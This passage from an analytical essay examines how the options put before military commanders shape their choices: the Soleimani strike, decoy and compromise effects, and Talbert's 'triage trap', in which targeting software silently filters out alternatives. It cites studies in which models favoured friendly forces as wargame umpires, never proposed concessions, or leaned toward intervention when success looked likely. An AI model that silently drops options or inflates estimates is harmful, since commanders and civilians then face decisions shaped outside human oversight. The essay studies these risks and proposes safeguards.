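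An NBC News report, published by MSNBC, gives a simpler reason for listing the option. Five current and former officials said that Trump had authorized the killing in June 2019, on the condition that Iranian aggression first caused an American's death. He kept the final decision on any specific operation. The contractor's death met the condition, so planners had good reason to list the option even if nobody wanted to influence Trump with it. This is the stronger of the two explanations because it rests on a specific order that several officials described, though both could be true.

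The accounts also disagree about when and how Trump decided. The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) describes the killing as one of several follow-up steps on a briefing slide, and says Trump unexpectedly chose it at that meeting. The Dispatch's summary of the memoir by Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, describes a more deliberate decision. Trump was angry that the militia strikes had spared Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and he and his senior advisers then drew up a contingency plan at his Mar-a-Lago resort to kill Soleimani if Iran escalated further. Esper says he urged Trump to consider lesser targets, with support from General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

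All of these sources had a stake in how the events were described. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani* notes that the Times relied on unnamed officials and that the administration was divided over intelligence about threats to US embassies. According to HuffPost, the Associated Press reported that some aides feared the strike had no legal justification. An official with such doubts might prefer to say that nobody meant the option seriously, and a former secretary might prefer to remember arguing for caution.

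The option Trump had rejected was still available a few days later, when he was angrier. It may also have changed what seemed extreme in later years. After US strikes on Iran in February 2026, the former State Department adviser Aaron David Miller told Fortune (2026) that the limited blowback from earlier provocations, including this killing, seemed to have shaped Trump's sense of risk.

### The attraction effect: how a bad option helps a similar one

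Psychologists have found in experiments that an option hardly anyone picks can change what people choose. One example is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

In the original experiment, which the US Navy funded, Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among products described by two numbers each (*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, 1982). In one question, one beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy, that cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40. The decoy was worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

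Students chose decoys only about 2% of the time, but the product that resembled the decoy gained popularity in 18 of 24 cases. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, and one car went from 44% to 66%. Adding a decoy couldn't make another product more popular if people judged each product on its own merits. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only about 3 points, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

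The blockade of an ally's port shows how this might work on a staff. The numbers are again invented:

| Option | Chance the port reopens in 30 days | US ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the blockading ships | 80% | 4 |
| Escort merchant ships | 60% | 1 |
| Strike with older missiles | 75% | 6 |

The strike with older missiles is worse than the ordinary strike on both measures, so no sensible admiral would pick it. But it gives an undecided admiral an easy argument for the ordinary strike, which is clearly better than at least one other option. If half of a group of officers chose the strike over the escort without the decoy, a gain as large as the students' would raise that share to about 59%. A decoy can also favor restraint. Adding an escort with half as many warships, a 55% chance of success and two ships lost would make the full escort look better.

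A staff that strictly required options to be distinguishable would merge the two strikes. But the "throwaways" that Brender saw staffs write alongside the commander's favorite plan could work as decoys, even if the staffs only meant to fill the list. So could a weak third option that a model adds because someone asked for three.

Later experiments disagree about how widely the effect applies. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it usually disappears when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room from a photo, and they question whether it matters in practice. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* likewise describes it as robust when options are described with numbers but rare when they are presented visually.

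The largest recent test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found more support for the effect. In it, 2,293 Americans chose among products such as laptops and apartments, shown in tables or bar graphs. The effect appeared in 23 of 24 conditions, and people chose the favored product about 1.5 times as often as its rival. The effect was weaker with graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the rival was shown between the favored product and the decoy. For the three products with newly written ratings, it was statistically significant in only 11 of the 24 conditions.

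Hasan and colleagues still described every product with two ratings, so their results don't resolve the doubts about richer choices. A staff's comparison table, with its ranks and weights, presents options much as these experiments do. A commander who talks through the plans at a map is probably less exposed to the effect.

### The compromise effect: how the middle option gains

The improbable options that the Times described rely on a different effect, the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it is the middle one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested this on 372 students. In one question, calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair. A 16-function calculator was chosen by 48% of students when the other two models had 8 and 24 functions, but by 26% when the others had 24 and 32, which made it the most basic. Across 11 such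 comparisons, an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was in the middle, and nine of the increases were statistically significant.

Suppose a president has to decide how many warships to send toward a hostile coast:

| List | Middle option |
|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 15 ships | 5 |
| 5, 15 or 30 ships | 15 |

A president who likes to choose the middle option would send three times as many ships if given the second list, although both lists offer 5 and 15. The middle of McChrystal's three options was 40,000 troops. If the options had been no new troops, 10,000 or 40,000, the middle would have been 10,000.

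Simonson also listed some options that he told students they couldn't have, and students still chose the neighboring options more often. The share choosing one calculator battery rose from 40% to 66% when an unavailable battery made it the middle choice. Similarly, an 85,000-troop option might make 40,000 look moderate even if everyone present considers 85,000 impossible.

Presidents and commanders have to defend their decisions, and Simonson tested how having to justify a choice affects it. He told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. This strengthened the attraction effect but hardly changed the compromise effect in the main study, although a smaller pilot had found a difference.

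The compromise effect has held up well. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied widely with study design, and the effect was more likely when options differed in more ways or had non-numerical features, as most military plans do. Ekström (2018) also found it outside the laboratory in *The (Un)compromise Effect*, using 63,494 fundraising letters with different sets of suggested donations.

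Trump's first decision in December 2019 fits the pattern, since he passed over the most extreme option and struck a militia. But one choice can't show that the list caused it, and in his second decision he chose the most extreme option. Even in Simonson's calculator question, slightly more than half of the students rejected the middle option. Officials who add an extreme option for effect should therefore expect a president to pick it sometimes.

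### Officers and political leaders

Nobody appears to have tested either effect on serving officers or national leaders choosing among military options. The nearest study of officers, *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making* (Mintz, Geva and colleagues, 1997), examined what happens when new options appear during a decision, not whether a decoy or a middle position changes the choice.

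Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* describes a 1995 study in which the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Eldar Shafir gave doctors and legislators extra options. Among family doctors, 53% prescribed a drug when they could choose between two, compared with 72% when there was only one to consider. Legislators deciding on hospital closures showed a similar drift toward the status quo. If military leaders behaved the same way, a longer list of attacks might make them more likely to wait.

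That result now looks doubtful, at least for doctors. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which 402 doctors saw prompts suggesting alternative treatments. Of those who saw two or more suitable alternatives, 62% chose an alternative, compared with 44% of those who saw only one. Showing more than two made no further difference. The trial didn't include legislators, so the earlier result may still hold for them.

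The effects might be weaker for officers, who train for years to compare plans, and for presidents, who have advisers to point out a bad comparison. But deciding about a war is harder than choosing a beer, and uncertain people may rely more on whatever comparison the list makes easy. The experiments give reason to expect some influence on commanders, but they don't show how large it would be.

### Comparing a model's list with a staff's list

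People also shape lists of options, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by habit. If the White House official was right about the missing 25,000, someone left that number out because the president might have liked it. Planners who have taken similar courses may, out of habit, all offer small, medium and large versions of the same campaign, and none may think to include an end date.

No complete list of options exists, so a model's list should be compared with the one a staff would have written.

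A model that left out options as often as a staff does would still be less safe, because many headquarters could use the same model and all miss the same option, while different staffs may overlook different things.

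## Whether the list of options matters more than the recommendation

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) bases a warning about military AI on the difference between a bad recommendation and a missing option. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, writes mainly about software that selects targets, but he thinks the same problem can arise in intelligence work and crisis decisions.

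### Talbert's argument

If a commander can see three plausible targets on a screen and accepts a wrong recommendation, that is automation bias. Talbert worries about what he calls the "triage trap", in which the software has already discarded two of the three targets and shows only its best guess, so the commander can only approve or reject it.

Automation bias and filtering need different remedies. Teaching officers to doubt the software's advice can reduce automation bias but does much less about filtering. An officer can carefully examine the one target on the screen, correctly judge it lawful and approve the strike without learning that the software dropped a target with fewer civilians nearby. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

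Talbert's logic is sound, but his examples support it unevenly. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted automatic classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Talbert concedes that the crews could see the contrary evidence, so this was automation bias. He also cites reports that Israeli officers spent little time reviewing targets from a system called Lavender, and notes that the reports are disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

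His clearest case of filtering comes from a training exercise. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras gave low priority to the feed showing a role-player in a simple disguise leaving by a side exit. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized the walk. Because people can sometimes recover what the software filters out, any estimate of the harm from filtering has to include the chance of recovery.

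A Royal Australian Air Force learning page now presents the same argument. That shows military interest in the idea but adds no evidence for it.

### When leaving an option out costs more

We can use a simple model to work out when filtering is a bigger concern than a bad recommendation. Suppose a commander chooses an option with probability p₁ if the staff recommends it, p₀ if it is on the list without a recommendation, and 0 if it is missing. Taking an unrecommended option off the list lowers its chance of being chosen by p₀. Failing to recommend a listed option that deserved it lowers that chance by p₁ − p₀. Removal has the larger effect only when p₀ is greater than half of p₁.

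All the numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison can go either way.

| | p₁ | p₀ | Lost by removing the option | Lost by withholding the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option with strong support | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Option with weak support | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Weak support is more typical of a list of three. If the commander follows the recommendation 60% of the time and always picks something from the list, each of the other two options is chosen 20% of the time on average. For an average option on a list of three, removal does more harm only if commanders follow the recommendation less than half the time. On a list of ten, they would have to follow it less than about 18% of the time. Commanders may well follow their staffs more often than that, so the list may not always matter more.

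But the average doesn't show that losing every option of one kind is much worse than losing one version of a strike. In the blockade of an ally's port, a commander who doesn't see the night strike can order the submarine strike instead, with much the same result. If the only proposal to negotiate is missing, the list has no similar option. With strong support, 40 commanders in 100 would have negotiated, and all 40 would now send ships or missiles.

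Someone may also notice the gap. Let r be the chance that a person restores the missing option in time, and assume that the commander then treats it like any other option on the list. The cost of removal falls to (1 − r) × p₀:

| Chance of restoring the option | Cost of removal, strong support | Cost of removal, weak support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
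| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Withholding the recommendation still causes a loss of 0.2 when the option has strong support and 0.4 when it has weak support. Filtering out the strongly supported option does more harm than withholding the recommendation if the chance of restoring the option is below one half, but filtering out the weakly supported option never does.

The effect of leaving out an option also depends on which commanders ask for it. Suppose that 40 commanders in 100 would choose negotiation if they saw it, and that 50 in 100 ask for it when it is missing. The omission changes no decisions if those 50 include all 40, and changes 40 decisions if they include none of them. People tend to ask for what they already want, as Obama did with his withdrawal date in 2009, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. The omission would most affect commanders who might have found negotiation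 persuasive on paper but wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

### How strongly recommendations pull

The model needs empirical values for p₁ and p₀, but the available experiments provide only weak evidence about them because they tested simpler decisions than choosing a course of action.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

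In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures understate the effect of wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the source had been extensively tested. Whether the source was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them.

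The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate their distrust. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, which is about the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524). Many of these cadets may already have had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

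Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits training for the cadets' better results. Training plausibly helped, but nobody randomly assigned it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't fully explain the gap. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

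Two other experiments also found little blind trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives a sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky, who worked on the experiment, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information closed the gap. However, people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching, and no real strike depended on the participants' answers.

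In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. However, a sample of 81 could miss a modest effect, and a label such as "rifle" is a weaker push than a recommendation to fire.

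If commanders resist recommendations as well as these people did, p₁ is close to p₀ and filtering is the bigger danger. But the aircraft task made resistance easy, because cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice and, in the easier rounds, could check the advice against the picture. A commander comparing war plans can't make that kind of check, and one who sees the machine's plan first may anchor on it, as the Army War College team apparently did.

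The cadet experiment can't measure filtering, because it always offered both "friendly" and "hostile" as options. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

### The case for trusting the process

An option left off the list can still reach the commander. Commanders can send a list back, and a good staff will add options of its own. The model may also suggest options that people miss, as the Air Force hopes its software will.

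If lists matter as much as Talbert thinks, adding a good option also matters a lot. Suppose a staff lists waiting as an option in half of all crises without a model and in 70% with one. With p₀ at 0.4, the share of crises in which the commander chooses to wait rises from 20% to 28%. These numbers are also assumptions, but the calculation shows why any assessment of a model that counts the options it omits should also count the ones it adds.

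New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* similarly argues that the important question in nuclear decisions is how AI tools compare with the procedures a president would use today, and that more AI support might improve those procedures. That is the right comparison, but outsiders can't make it because so little is public about the president's current options.

Some scholars count filtering as a benefit. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites the philosopher Karina Vold's suggestion that AI could help commanders by limiting and ranking the courses of action they consider. Army practice already allows something similar, since the handbook that Kuczynski worked on lets a commander who is very short of time tell the staff to develop only one course of action. But that commander knows the staff hasn't worked out any others, while one who sees the top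 ten of 300 machine-written plans may think the software has covered everything.

The argument that people will restore missing options holds only if they have time to do so. The political scientist Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that organizations may cut the time for checking a machine's output once they get used to relying on it (their brief appears in Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*). If a headquarters gets plans in eight seconds and uses the saved time to decide sooner instead of questioning them, it will restore fewer options.

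Longer lists can also make restraint harder. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software removes this practical limit. Shereshevsky says this is theory, and that an army determined to strike as much as possible might do so without AI. Still, the kind of option added matters, because adding thousands of targets is very different from adding one proposal to negotiate.

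### AI advice about going to war

The debate is more serious when the decision is whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller expect governments to use AI more directly in these decisions, though they acknowledge this is still speculative.

Erskine worries about what she calls "predicted permissibility". Judging whether a war is justified involves uncertain facts and conflicting principles, and a system that returns one confident answer can make the matter look settled. She wants leaders to learn that these outputs are statistical guesses, so that they are less likely to defer to the outputs or disregard alternatives. These concerns correspond closely to automation bias and the loss of options. But education mainly addresses deference, because a leader who understands statistics still can't see an option that the software left out.

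Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, scholars of international relations, are more hopeful. In a nuclear crisis, each side may mistake the other's defensive preparations for an attack. They argue that AI could find patterns that analysts miss and help leaders see that an opponent is acting out of fear, perhaps because of something the leaders themselves did. A president who considers that possibility has a reason to ask for an option that reassures the opponent. Wheeler and Holmes rely on theory and on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they describe what AI might contribute rather than what current models do.

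The disagreement is partly about what people will ask the software. Asking why the other side might be afraid invites new options, while asking whether a war will succeed produces a single estimate. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the second question because a reasonable prospect of success is one of the traditional conditions for a just war. Renic fears that the speed and false confidence of machine-assisted decisions will make leaders less sensitive to the tragedy of violence.

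There is some evidence that estimates of success strongly influence the models themselves. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked a model whether to intervene militarily in 640 invented situations, 100 times each. High domestic support and a high probability of success were the strongest predictors of a decision to intervene. Chupilkin supplied the probability of success, but a real staff might get it from another model. The models that umpired wargames at Fort Leavenworth tended to favor friendly forces, so an overly optimistic estimate from one model could lead another to recommend going to war.

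It is uncertain how much leaders would listen to AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers generally trusted AI, and trusted it more when people oversaw it. But the survey measured attitudes rather than choices, and these officers only advise on war, while political leaders make the final decision.

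### Safeguards for the option set

Talbert proposes three checks. One person should find a target and a different person should approve the strike. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has made a first judgment, and whoever authorizes the strike should explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. He reports no tests of these checks and admits that they require people and time, which a crew facing incoming missiles may not have.

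All three safeguards seem better suited to automation bias than to the problem Talbert describes. An officer can explain in one sentence why a target qualifies without knowing what the software discarded. Talbert partly accepts this, saying that later checks can't fully prevent the trap unless doctrine also specifies what the software must show. Four other safeguards deal with the list of options more directly.

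Staffs could draft their own options before they look at the model's. This should reduce anchoring, but it won't help when both lists have the same gap, like the missing Taiwan issue at the War College. The brigade at Fort Polk drafted first but had no comparison group, and every participant in the cadet experiment answered before seeing the advice, so neither case shows how much the order matters. Giving half the participants in the cadet experiment the advice first would have tested this.

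Commands could require at least one restrained option on every strategic list. In simulations, prompts about de-escalation have made models act with more restraint. These simulations are the nearest thing to a controlled test of this idea, but they measured what the model chose, not what a commander would do with a longer list. A staff could also meet the requirement with one weak line about diplomacy. If p₀ for that line is 0.05, adding it changes one decision in twenty. Because of the compromise effect, the line might even make commanders more likely to choose a limited strike, which would become the middle option. The rule should therefore require as much detail for the restrained option as for a strike, including who talks to whom, how long the force waits and what would end the wait.

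*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that legal and policy limits work better when built into the software and the command process than when applied through occasional outside reviews. A planning tool could, for example, prevent staff from submitting a form until they have filled in the restrained option. This rule would be easy to enforce, but it should apply only when the decision to use force is still open.

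A record of discarded options would make it easier to restore them. In the strongly supported case, raising the chance of restoration from 10% to 40% would cut the loss from removing an option from 0.36 to 0.24. Nobody will read 290 rejected plans in a crisis, so the record should group them by kind and give a reason for each group. For example, it could say that negotiation scored zero because the simulated enemy can't accept a deal, which would let a staff officer question that assumption.

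A log of discarded options would also help after the decision. Sarah Logan, who studies AI and accountability, points out that governments produce documents when they deliberate about war, and that people later use them to hold leaders to account. She worries that AI will leave a less certain record. The log would fill part of that gap, though it would omit any option the model never wrote. Her argument is about accountability, so it would take a separate trial to learn whether such a log changes the decisions themselves.

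Finally, staffs could collect separate drafts from several models. If each of three models omits the option to wait half the time, and their omissions are independent, all three will omit it 12.5% of the time. If they always omit it together, the figure stays at 50%. The fixed-list simulations give only weak, mixed evidence of how much the models' own lists would overlap. Models differed in how often they chose nuclear options, which suggests less overlap, but none in Payne's games chose a concession, which suggests more.

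Erskine and Miller warn that, with several systems, rival agencies could send a leader competing AI assessments in the middle of a nuclear crisis. Merging the assessments first might leave only what they have in common. A staff that uses several models should instead look hardest at options that only one of them proposed, since a single model would probably have missed those.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy, wants governments to give someone the permanent job of challenging AI-assisted analysis. Osonde Osoba, who studies AI governance, recommends regular exercises in which a team looks for blind spots introduced by AI. Such a team could measure the chance of restoration directly. It would have a model list options for an invented crisis, then give some staffs the full list and others a copy with the one restrained option secretly deleted. The share of staffs with the shortened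 list that put the option back is r, and the choices of the commanders who received the full list give a first estimate of p₀.
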